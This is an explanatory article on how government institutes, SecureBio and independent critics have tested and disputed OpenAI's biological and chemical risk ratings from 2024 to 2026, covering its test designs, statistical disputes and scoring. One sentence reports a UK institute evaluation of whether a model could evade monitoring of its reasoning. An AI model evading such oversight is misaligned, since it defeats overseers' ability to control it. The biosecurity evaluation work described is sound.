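# How outsiders have tested and criticised OpenAI's biological and chemical risk ratings

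## What OpenAI rates, and who outside the company checks it

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, rates its most capable AI models before it releases them. One rating covers how far a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and it determines which safeguards OpenAI must have in place. The company wrote the scale, runs the core tests and decides the rating. Since 2024, government institutes in the United States and Britain, a biosecurity nonprofit and independent critics have tested the same models or disputed OpenAI's tests, its ratings or the way it reported them.

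The scale comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy for rating dangerous capabilities and matching safeguards to them. OpenAI issued the first version in December 2023 and the second, whose wording it still uses, in April 2025. The policy covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release and some systems it uses only internally. Its three categories are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). The policy addresses severe harms, by which OpenAI means events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

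### What High and Critical mean

OpenAI rates a model High in biology and chemistry if it gives a "novice" meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which is closer to a science graduate than to a random member of the public. The help counts only if it goes beyond what the same person could have done with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. The rating therefore doesn't depend on whether a rival chatbot is just as helpful.

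A model is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's top class, which covers agents that spread easily and cause high mortality. A model is also Critical if, once connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human intervention. This second condition includes agents that governments already regulate as well as new ones.

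Neither definition includes a number. OpenAI has not said how much help is "meaningful", and much of the later argument is about that word. Neither definition covers help to an expert who wants to make a known agent, which falls between the two levels. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet the company's duties under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice, uses the High and Critical wording for its Tiers 2 and 3. Tier 1, the lowest, includes models that only lower barriers for experts.

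A High rating requires OpenAI to have safeguards against misuse working before release, and to keep the model under tighter security during development. In practice, the safeguards are some mix of training the model to refuse, monitoring users' requests and the model's answers, and limiting the most sensitive uses to people the company has vetted. A Critical rating requires safeguards during development as well, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. The policy also commits the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

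OpenAI has not yet had to apply the Critical rules in biology, but it has in cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in an unreleased model, Astra. It paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and extended monitoring to all of the model's work as an agent, including during training. Less than four weeks later, it released the model to the public. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. So a Critical rating did not rule out a broad release in the one case where OpenAI has applied it.

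### Who decides

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests on the model. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score that the company sets beforehand and treats only as a sign that the model may have reached a given risk level. The results go into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has reached the level or that it has not, or ask for deeper work such as expert probing or laboratory studies. OpenAI describes the decision as a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including how much the group trusts the tests, and no formula turns the scores into a rating.

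The group makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes every final decision and can do so without the group's participation. Leadership also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

No outsider has a vote at any of these steps, and the policy doesn't guarantee that one will see the model in time. OpenAI commits to bringing in independent evaluators only if it judges that a release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". The 2026 governance document has even weaker wording, under which OpenAI "may" seek input from external experts.

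The public gets the system card, the safety report that OpenAI publishes with a model. It states the rating, the test results behind it and the safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, opens with the ratings of three models and then describes the company's work on their risks before release. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise such disclosures, for instance to protect intellectual property or for safety. Critics without special access to the model have little other evidence to work from.

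### The ratings since 2024

These are the main determinations in biology and chemistry.

| Date | Model | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | o1 | Medium |
| April 2025 | o3 | Below High |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | High |
| First half of 2026 | GPT-5.5 | High |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | High |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | High |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | High |

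OpenAI's 2023 policy included a Medium level, which the company dropped in the 2025 rewrite. OpenAI raised its rating to High in the *ChatGPT agent System Card*, which covers a model that can browse the web and run code on a user's behalf, but conceded that it had no "definitive evidence" for the decision. Its most recent rating is in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). As of early December 2026, OpenAI has rated no released model Critical in biology and chemistry, though it has rated GPT-6 Astra and both GPT-6.2 models Critical in cybersecurity.

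The unbroken run of High ratings is less informative than it seems, because High has no subdivisions. A model that has just become useful to a novice gets the same rating as one that barely stops short of helping an expert invent something new. ChatGPT agent and GPT-6.2 Astra, sixteen months apart, are both rated High. By 2026, the interesting disagreement had therefore moved to the boundary between High and Critical. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a newsletter review of the latest card, Mowshowitz (2026) doubted that those two models deserved Critical in biology, but was "not so confident that they don't".

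### What an outsider can check

A critic can dispute a rating by arguing that the scores are wrong, that the tests miss the danger, or that the conclusion does not follow from the tests.

When a model refuses a test question, its score doesn't show whether it could have answered correctly. OpenAI says it aims to test a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, but GPT-6 Astra refused a good many questions in its tests, so OpenAI also reported a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. One test has 60 multiple-choice questions on laboratory troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people learn by practice and seldom write down. Astra scored 63% on it, or 90% with refusals counted as correct, and the indicative threshold is 80%. Whether the model passed therefore depends on how refusals are counted. The true figure lies somewhere between the two scores.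 An outside tester with access to a version that does not refuse could find it, but the card gives readers only the range.

Outsiders don't need access to the model to judge whether OpenAI's tests measure the danger. OpenAI hypothesises that one of the main obstacles for a would-be attacker is practical laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, so its four tests for High ask about those things in writing. Good written answers are only indirect evidence that a model can help a person complete an experiment. Uplift studies measure this directly by comparing how well people do at a task with and without the model, ideally in a real laboratory. They take far more time and money than a question set. OpenAI has drawn on some uplift studies and acknowledges that further ones may change its conclusion about GPT-6 Astra.

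Chemistry is the least tested area. OpenAI rates biology and chemistry as a single category, prioritises biological tests because biological weapons could do more damage, and uses the results as the indicator for chemistry too. The GPT-6 Astra card has ten tests under the joint heading, including two that the company is retiring, and all ten are biological. The eight tests in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which is about a model for life-science research, are also biological. The addendum has a section on medicinal chemistry, but OpenAI put it under beneficial capabilities.

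The argument from severity is a fair reason to test biology first, but it doesn't show that a model good at virology protocols is also good at making a toxic compound, and OpenAI's policy contains no evidence of this. The gap probably matters little for now, since any model that reaches High on its biology results should also get safeguards against chemical misuse. It would matter for a model that was strong in chemistry but fell below High in biology, and also at Critical, where the part of the definition about full automation mentions only biological threats.

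Two people can accept every test score and still disagree about the rating. GPT-6 Astra exceeded the indicative threshold on three of the four tests for High, and OpenAI concluded that it should treat the model as High as a precaution, adding that two of the three may now be too easy to tell strong models apart. The model stayed below the threshold on all four tests for Critical, and OpenAI concluded that it need not treat the model as Critical. OpenAI deliberately treats high scores as a reason for caution and low scores as reassurance. It says in its governance document that some tests can help to rule a level out, but that passing them does not establish that a model has reached it. If a test overrates a model, OpenAI applies some unnecessary safeguards. The danger is that a test underrates a model, and OpenAI now relies on low scores at the Critical boundary.

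Three organisations do most of the outside testing that involves access to the models themselves. One is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology that evaluates AI models for national security risks. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is its British counterpart and also had "Safety" in its name until 2025. Its work goes well beyond biology. For example, OpenAI reports in the GPT-6 Astra card the institute's findings on whether the model could evade people or software monitoring its reasoning.

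SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit and OpenAI's best-known outside examiner in biology, had access to GPT-6.2 Astra from 26 October 2026 and, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), delivered its final report to OpenAI four days before the release. SecureBio also wrote the 322 virology questions that make up one of OpenAI's own four tests for High.

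## The GPT-4 experiment and the Medium rating of o1, 2024

On 31 January 2024, a few weeks after the first version of its framework, OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, the largest experiment of its kind up to then. It measured whether GPT-4 helped people find the information they would need to make a biological weapon. The results for GPT-4, and for o1 later that year, are no guide to what a current model can do, because both models are far weaker than the ones OpenAI sells now. The arguments about how to interpret such results are still relevant.

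The study had 100 participants. Half were biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and half were people who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each group, OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people to use only the internet and 25 to use the internet and GPT-4. Each participant worked alone on five written tasks in a supervised session of up to five hours. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, wrote one task for each stage of an attack, from the initial idea to release, and based each on a different agent so that nobody would learn a complete process. Graders who didn't know which participants had used GPT-4 marked the answers out of 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how hard participants found it.

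With GPT-4, accuracy rose by an average of 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, and completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41 respectively. People with GPT-4 were no faster or more inventive. None of the differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

The GPT-4 study provides little evidence on whether a model helps specialists more than beginners, the question that would soon separate one rating from the next. GPT-4 appeared to help the experts more than the students, but the two groups used different versions of it. The experts had a research version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. The students had the public version, and some of them spent a fair amount of time trying to get past its refusals. The students were also better educated than OpenAI had planned, with a median age of 25.

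### The dispute over the statistics

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, argued in his newsletter that OpenAI had hidden a real effect by using the wrong test. The disagreement is about OpenAI's use of the Bonferroni correction, a standard precaution. Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time, so a team that runs many tests will get some significant results by luck. The correction guards against this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests.

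OpenAI compared people with and without GPT-4 on five measures, for five tasks, in two groups, which makes 50 comparisons. If GPT-4 had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. OpenAI divided the 5% threshold to correct for this, but it doesn't state the number it divided by. Dividing by 50 would set the threshold for each test at 0.1% and bring the overall chance of a false positive back to about 5%.

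The cost is that real effects have to be much larger before they count. Take an invented case in which scores on one task have a standard deviation of 2 points. With 25 people on each side, the GPT-4 users would need to lead by these margins:

| Number of comparisons | Threshold for each | Lead needed, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.95 points |
| 10 | 0.5% | 1.52 points |
| 50 | 0.1% | 1.85 points |

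Chance would produce a lead of 1.2 points about 2% of the time. A researcher would report this result as an effect if they had planned only that test, but not if they had planned ten or 50.

Marcus argued that the correction is meant for studies in which a scientist tries many unrelated comparisons without a hypothesis. OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis in advance, that GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and could have pooled the accuracy scores and tested them once. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the result would then have been significant. A reader commenting on Marcus's post objected that the paper reports dozens of outcomes and needs a correction, and that skipping such corrections helped cause psychology's replication crisis.

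The reader is right if the aim is to find out which tasks GPT-4 helps with, but whether it helps at all matters more for an early warning, and on that question Marcus is right. Still, pooled accuracy is a convenient measure to choose after seeing the results. A plan publicly registered beforehand, which both Marcus and the reader asked for, would have removed the doubt.

Some of Marcus's other evidence is weaker. At one task, four of 25 experts with GPT-4 succeeded, against one of 25 without it, which he read as a possible fourfold improvement. But if five successes were spread at random among 50 people, four or more would be in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. He also noted that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compared this to five coin tosses all coming up tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 group happened to include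 better biologists, it would tend to lead on every task.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have replied to Marcus directly, but it had already conceded much of his case in the study. Besides the footnote, it acknowledged that 100 participants were enough to detect only very large effects. It also wrote that, in tests of dangerous capabilities, missing a danger may be far worse than raising a false alarm, while standard statistical methods mostly guard against false alarms. Given these concessions, OpenAI could have led with the pooled result and presented the corrected one as a caution. It did the reverse, and the press reported that GPT-4 posed a slight risk at most.

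Even a significant gain of 0.88 points wouldn't have shown that GPT-4 was dangerous. OpenAI treated 8 out of 10 as a score that deserved concern, but admitted that nobody knew what level of access to information would be dangerous. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought that "mild uplift" might overstate the results, as might the conclusion of a similar study by the think tank RAND. Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government lab that later began working with OpenAI on biological testing, also noted that the GPT-4 experiments had covered only written tasks.

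### Why OpenAI rated o1 Medium

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, early models in a new family that reasons at length before answering. It rated both Medium for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. GPT-4o, its previous main model, had been rated Low.

Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI rated a model Medium if it gave meaningful help to experts who wanted to create a known threat, and High if it enabled someone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, to create one. OpenAI could release a Medium model without added safeguards, but a High model only after safeguards had reduced its risk to Medium. OpenAI still added some protections at Medium, including new rules on refusals and the removal of sensitive material from the training data.

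The rating therefore combined two claims, that o1 helped experts and that it did not enable novices. OpenAI's *o1 system card* of September has decent evidence for the first. Six biologists spent a week using a version of o1-preview without safety training to answer long questions about biological threats. All six found it significantly more useful than the internet alone, and two said it gave them information they wouldn't have found online. OpenAI also asked 44 biology experts to compare the model's answers with good answers that other experts had written using the internet. They preferred o1-preview's answers 72% of the time for accuracy and 74% for ease of carrying out in a laboratory. The figures for GPT-4o were about 52% and 54%, roughly level with the human experts.

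OpenAI released the full o1 in December with a second card, the *o1 system card* (2024). The model won comparisons like these 75% of the time on accuracy and 80% on ease of execution. The card also describes a new exercise in which biosecurity and chemistry experts from Signature Science, a national-security contractor, tried to get the model's help in designing novel weapons. They rated 22 of their 34 scenarios Medium and 12 Low. They found that the model summarised the published literature well but was little more help than existing resources in designing something new that would work.

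In both cards, OpenAI justified the claim about novices by saying that making a biological threat "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". That may well have been true in 2024, but OpenAI had no laboratory results to support it. When it released o1-preview, it was still developing laboratory tests with Los Alamos, and meanwhile used three sets of multiple-choice questions as an early indicator.

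### Righetti's critique

Luca Righetti (2024) examined those three sets in *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence published between the two cards. Righetti worked for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had funded two of the three sets, but wrote in a personal capacity. Righetti argued that the published scores weren't enough to determine whether o1-preview was High, without claiming that it was, and doubted that OpenAI could determine this either.

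A written test can show that a model probably can't coach a novice through laboratory work, but only if the test is clearly easier than that coaching and the model clearly fails it. A pass proves much less, because a model may do well on paper and still be of little use to a beginner whose experiment has gone wrong. In an earlier post, *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, Righetti described how, as a result, companies move on to a harder test each time models pass one, and no pass ever settles whether the model is dangerous.

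ProtocolQA met the first condition but not the second. The research organisation FutureHouse wrote its 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols. The final version of o1-preview scored 81%. FutureHouse had reported about 79% for human experts with internet access, so the model had matched them on one of the tests meant to show that it was below High. OpenAI published the model's score without the human score.

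The second test, which OpenAI built with Gryphon, covers tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. o1-preview scored 69% before safety training and 67% after it, and GPT-4o also scored 67%. OpenAI described the 69% as a "non-trivial" improvement, but Righetti thought it looked trivial. The bigger problem was that OpenAI gave no human score, so readers couldn't tell whether 69% was poor or excellent. A perfect score may not have been possible either, because test questions can contain errors. In MMLU, a widely used benchmark, only 43% of the virology questions were free of them.

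Only Cloning Scenarios, another FutureHouse set, with 33 questions about planning multi-step work with DNA, showed a clear gap. Before safety training, o1-preview scored 39%, compared with about 60% for experts and 20% for guessing. But the experts had specialised software and could break a problem into parts, and o1-preview had neither advantage. FutureHouse had also designed the questions to test whether models could assist professional biologists, so a model could fail them and still be useful to a novice. Righetti found it odd that four of the five results OpenAI reported were exactly 39.4%, but this is less strange than it sounds because each question is worth three percentage points and 39.4% is 13 correct answers. With so few questions, the margin of error is also about 17 points either way, a range from just above guessing to just below the experts.

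Righetti also questioned testing a model by itself. In an earlier OpenAI test with long biology questions, novices scored 20–30% with the internet alone and 50–70% with both the internet and GPT-4o. GPT-4o alone later scored close to zero on what seem to be similar questions. The comparison is shaky because OpenAI may have changed the questions or the marking between the tests. If it is valid, a model's own score can badly underestimate what a beginner could do with its help.

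Most of OpenAI's scores also came from a near-final version of o1-preview rather than the finished model, which scored eight points higher on ProtocolQA. OpenAI gave no final figures for the other two sets.

OpenAI's own framework allowed it to release o1-preview only if the model was below High, so it needed some evidence that this was the case. Two of the three tests provided very little, and the third was small and only loosely relevant. OpenAI could fairly answer that no company can prove a negative, and that doubt about the tests isn't evidence that o1-preview was High. Righetti credited OpenAI with publishing enough detail to make the criticism possible, which other companies often didn't do.

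### What the December card added

OpenAI published the full o1 card on 5 December. It included several of the missing comparisons with experts, though it is unclear whether Righetti's post prompted OpenAI to add them. This table compares the scores from both cards with the human figures.

| Test | o1-preview or o1 | Human experts | Human figure in OpenAI's card? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, multiple choice | 81% | about 79% | No |
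| Cloning Scenarios | 36–39% | about 60% | No |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 67–69% | 57% median, 80% consensus | From December |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | below 42% | 42% median, 57% consensus | From December |
| BioLP-Bench | 33–36% | 38% | From December |

The most useful change was to ProtocolQA. OpenAI removed the answer choices, so that the models had to explain in their own words how to fix each protocol, and gave the new version to 19 scientists with PhDs and at least a year of laboratory experience. Every model scored below the scientists' median of 42%. With answer choices, o1-preview had scored 81%, so the original format must have raised its score considerably. The new test gave OpenAI a fair answer to Righetti, because the model did fall short of experts on it.

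The new figures on tacit knowledge support the critic's case more. No model reached the experts' consensus score of 80%, which pools their answers, but all of them beat the median expert's 57%, including GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rated Low. Perhaps the models already knew more than a typical specialist about what goes wrong in a laboratory, or the questions didn't test whatever stops a novice. Either way, the test isn't good evidence that o1 was below High. The median seems the better comparison, because a novice can't usually consult a panel of experts, yet OpenAI was still using 80% as the indicative threshold for its tacit-knowledge test in 2026.

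BioLP-Bench is a published set of short-answer questions similar to the new ProtocolQA. Righetti had complained that OpenAI reported no other troubleshooting tests, and had cited o1-preview's 36% on BioLP-Bench as essentially equal to the experts' 38%. OpenAI added the test in December and described the same scores, just as accurately, as slightly below the baseline. The baseline is weak because it came from graduate students, which the benchmark's creator attributed to a lack of money in a comment on *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*. The creator was more worried that tests of supposedly similar skills gave such different results. An older version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48% on ProtocolQA and 7% on BioLP-Bench, while GPT-4o scored 53% and 17%.

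OpenAI did not meet other requests. It dropped Cloning Scenarios from the list instead of repeating it with software tools, and it again tested a near-final model. It reported that o1 scored 59% on 350 virology questions from SecureBio, but gave no human score for comparison. It warned that its results were a lower bound on what users might get out of the model, but did not estimate how much higher the true level could be. There were still no results from a laboratory. OpenAI nevertheless kept o1 at Medium. Its *o3-mini system card* gave its next reasoning model the same rating in January 2025, a few months before OpenAI abolished the level.

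### The US and British institutes test o1

The US and UK governments' AI Safety Institutes, as they were then called, also tested an early version of o1 during a limited period of access and gave OpenAI their initial findings before the launch. On 18 December, almost two weeks after the launch, they published a joint technical report on biology, cybersecurity and software development (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The British institute withheld its biology findings, so only the American ones are public.

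The US institute used five of the eight question sets in FutureHouse's LAB-Bench collection, a total of 1,166 multiple-choice questions. The five were ProtocolQA, Cloning Scenarios, and sets on DNA and protein sequences, scientific figures, and tables from research papers. For comparison, the institute gave the same questions to o1-preview, GPT-4o and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and used FutureHouse's scores for human experts.

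NIST's official summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, describes o1's performance in biology as generally comparable to that of the best reference models. OpenAI's rating, however, didn't depend on how o1 compared with other models. The model matched human experts on the set about tables and scored below them on the other four.

The institute then let the models write and run Python code with standard biology packages on the sequence and cloning questions, for which the human experts had used software. With these tools, o1 improved substantially on sequences and came close to the experts, but it barely improved on cloning. When the institute ran each cloning question 20 times and took the most frequent answer, however, o1 with tools reached the expert level. So a newer model with basic software and a simple vote could close the one clear gap in OpenAI's September evidence,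 at least on 33 questions. Righetti had suspected that a better set-up might do this, although the institute's earlier pilot had found no clear benefit from tools alone.

Scoring rules also seem to explain part of why OpenAI and the US institute disagreed about whether models matched experts on ProtocolQA. OpenAI found that o1-preview scored slightly above the experts' published score, while the institute found that the newer o1 scored below the experts. OpenAI used the majority answer from 32 attempts. The institute used ordinary accuracy and raised the experts' score by giving them the credit a random guess would have earned on each question they skipped. The two also tested different models, so it is hard to say how much each factor contributed.

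The institute's results supported OpenAI's more cautious reading in one respect. The institute rewrote five types of sequence question, 40 of each, so that the models had to supply their own answers. Scores mostly fell, as they had when OpenAI did the same to ProtocolQA. Harsh marking accounted for some of the drop, since many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 where the answer key had 379.

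US AISI and UK AISI called these results preliminary and said nobody should take them as a judgement on whether o1 was safe to release. The version of o1 they tested had trouble using tools and formatting its output, and they warned that a better-adjusted version might score higher. They also had little time, tried only basic software, and spent far less on each task than a human would have cost. They didn't comment on the Medium rating.

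The US institute cautioned that its multiple-choice tests were most informative when a model does badly, which is close to Righetti's argument. It wrote that once a model reaches expert level, testers need other evidence, such as uplift studies in a real laboratory. Without such studies, the institute remained uncertain how o1's abilities translated into risk.

Evidence of that kind was still scarce a year later, when *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot study, reported few public attempts to measure the effect systematically. A randomised trial by the research group Active Site, discussed in the 2026 forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, later found that access to language models did not significantly improve novices' performance on laboratory tasks relevant to biological threats. This result makes it more plausible that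 OpenAI was right to keep o1 below High, though the company had no comparable evidence at the time.

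## o3 and the Virology Capabilities Test, April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released o3, its next major reasoning model after o1, and rated it below High in biology and chemistry. The same month, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about laboratory problems in virology. o3 outscored 94% of the virologists who took the test, even though SecureBio had given each of them questions from their own speciality.

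These results are compatible, because OpenAI's rating concerns what a novice could do with a model, while the VCT measures how good the model's advice is. But OpenAI had defended its rating of o1 partly by citing tests on which models did worse than experts, and on this harder test almost no expert scored as high as o3.

### How SecureBio built the test

SecureBio wanted to measure the kind of help that laboratory scientists get from experienced colleagues. A scientist whose experiment has failed describes what they did, often shows a picture of the result, and asks what to change. Much of the answer is tacit knowledge, which is hard to test and hard to find when working alone.

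According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. They each had at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and almost six years on average. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, and writers and reviewers didn't know each other's identities. SecureBio discarded any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, of which 221 include an image.

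The questions cover virology methods that could serve either medicine or a weapons programme, along with some closely related methods. SecureBio left out general molecular and cell biology, and a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous. The techniques in the test are therefore all standard ones that researchers use daily for beneficial work, so a high score is only indirect evidence of ability at the most dangerous tasks. SecureBio argues that the same troubleshooting skill applies to harmless and harmful methods. It later wrote separate, unpublished tests on molecular biology and on the human pathogens that most concern biosecurity experts.

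### The all-or-nothing scoring

Each question describes a scenario and lists four to ten statements about it. The solver gets credit only for selecting every true statement and no false ones.

This makes it hard to guess the right answer. Five true-or-false statements have 32 possible combinations of answers, and only one is right. A blind guess therefore succeeds about 3% of the time, compared with 20% on an ordinary multiple-choice question with five options. With ten statements, the chance falls to 1 in 1,024.

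The scoring is also hard on people who know a lot but not everything. Suppose a solver judges each statement correctly with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of getting a five-statement question right is then p^5:

| Accuracy on each statement | Score on five-statement questions |
|---|---|
| 50% (coin toss) | 3% |
| 74% | 22% |
| 85% | 44% |
| 95% | 77% |

The second and third rows come close to the actual scores of the average virologist and o3. On these assumptions, o3 scored twice as high because it judged 85% of the statements correctly, compared with the virologist's 74%. Its advantage is real but smaller than the headline scores suggest. This calculation is only a rough guide, because the real questions vary in length and the statements within a question are related.

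### How o3 compared with the virologists

SecureBio based the human scores on 36 virologists, who answered questions in the areas they had named as their expertise. They could use the internet, and they hadn't written or reviewed any of the questions they answered. They averaged 22.1%, and o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test.

The virologists answered different questions, so SecureBio compared o3 with each of them on that person's own set. The model beat 34 of the 36, or 94%. With a group this small, the true figure for similar virologists could be from about 81% to 99%, but o3 would be well above the typical specialist even at the low end.

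Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, give figures for OpenAI's earlier models too. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, so this is an account by one of the test's publishers. It puts o3 at the 95th percentile, a trivial difference from SecureBio's figure. The comparison with OpenAI's ratings is more interesting:

| Model | Virologists outscored | OpenAI's rating at release |
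|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | Low |
| o1 | 89% | Medium |
| o3 | 94% | Below High |

By this measure, a model that OpenAI had rated Low was already slightly better than the median virologist. Either OpenAI's ratings had lagged far behind the models' abilities, or expert-level answers to such questions don't give a novice much dangerous capability, but the VCT can't show which is true.

The virologists' low scores surprised SecureBio. Its explanation is that the answer key records a consensus of several experts, which individual experts are worse at identifying than SecureBio had expected. A language model has learned from papers, patents and online forums across the whole field, so asking one is a little like asking a crowd. A virologist in a laboratory can also consult colleagues or run another experiment, which the test doesn't allow.

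The answer key may also contain errors. SecureBio noticed a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the key, and it is hard to tell who is right when the models outperform the people who wrote it. There are probably too few such cases to change the result. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) thought it implausible that errors could affect half the questions, given how thoroughly SecureBio had reviewed them.

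### Why OpenAI rated o3 below High

OpenAI concluded in its *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) that o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It considered the risk limited because such experts already know a great deal. OpenAI had rated o1 Medium for this kind of help, but o3 was the first release under the 2025 framework, which has no Medium level. OpenAI also wrote that several tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, and that it expected them to do so in the near future.

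A model can diagnose failed experiments better than most virologists and still not enable a novice to make a weapon. Each VCT question starts after a trained person has run an experiment, noticed a problem and described it well. A novice would have to get that far, understand the model's advice, carry it out by hand and then do the same at every later step. OpenAI could therefore accept SecureBio's result in full and still rate o3 below High.

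However, OpenAI had little evidence of its own that o3 was below High. Only two of its four biology tests gave it any reason to think so. On a third, which asked long written questions about the five stages of making a biological threat, the version of o3 without trained refusals scored above 20% at every stage, and OpenAI noted that the test was nearly too easy to be useful. On the fourth, a set of virology questions from SecureBio, every model beat the average human.

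One test was the open-ended version of ProtocolQA, on which all the models scored below the experts' consensus of 54%. One version of o3, with web access and without refusals, scored 43%, just above the median expert's 42%. In July, OpenAI lowered this score after doing more to remove answers that the model might have found online. This test supports the rating fairly well.

The other was OpenAI's multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, where the conclusion depends on which human score is used for comparison. As in the o1 card, no model reached the experts' pooled score of 80%, but o3 beat 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. In its 2026 system cards, OpenAI uses the 80th-percentile expert as the indicative threshold for its other three High tests and keeps the pooled score only for this one. If OpenAI had used the 80th-percentile threshold here too, o3 would have passed this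 test in April 2025.

Hendrycks and Hiscott objected that companies were setting thresholds so high that real virologists might fall below them. Such a threshold would class someone with the skills to cause serious harm as not concerning. This is a good argument against requiring a model to beat a panel of experts, but it doesn't show that a model with a virologist's score is as dangerous as a virologist. A virologist also has manual skill, a laboratory and years of experience, none of which affect the score.

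They also argued that companies shouldn't wait for proof, because safeguards can take months to build and a model is available to everyone in the meantime. OpenAI partly agreed, saying in the o3 card that it was investing more in safeguards to prepare for a High model. In June, Axios reported in *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected some of o3's successors to reach that level.

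A few weeks after o3's release, OpenAI's rival Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had reached a level much like OpenAI's High. OpenAI had kept o3 below High even though it thought its models were close to that level. The two companies differed mainly in where they put the burden of proof. As of mid-June, o3 still had the highest published score on the VCT, but Anthropic's decision didn't rest on virology questions alone, since it had run ten biology tests to OpenAI's four by Ho and Berg's count.

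Ho and Berg found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop bioweapons, but they still thought Anthropic's precaution was largely justified. The same reasoning would have supported a High rating for o3. OpenAI took the precautionary approach in July, when it rated ChatGPT agent High even though the model did no better than its predecessors on the virology questions.

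### How OpenAI adopted the test

OpenAI had used SecureBio's virology questions since December 2024, but first published a human score for comparison in the o3 system card. The average human score was 40%, so o1, which scored 59%, was probably well above it too, if OpenAI used the same format both times.

OpenAI had the models choose a single answer to each question, which is easier than selecting all the true statements, the format SecureBio recommends. Every model OpenAI reported, including GPT-4o, scored above the human average, so the result did little to distinguish a model rated Low from one on the verge of High. OpenAI used the same format and human average for ChatGPT agent in July 2025.

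OpenAI later switched to the all-or-nothing scoring. In the GPT-5.6 card of July 2026, it describes a set of 350 questions with four to ten statements each and gives credit only for a fully correct answer. The human scores come from SecureBio's paper, in which an expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%. OpenAI rounds this to 31% as an estimate of what an 80th-percentile expert would score, and uses it as the indicative threshold. The approximation is reasonable, because each person in a group of 36 accounts for almost three percentile points.

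It is less clear whether the human scores came from the same set of questions that OpenAI used. SecureBio's published test has 322 questions, but the set in the July card has 350. In the GPT-6 Astra card two months later, OpenAI gives the number as 322 and keeps the 31% threshold, but does not explain why the number changed. The difference is too small to affect any rating, since recent models score far above 31%.

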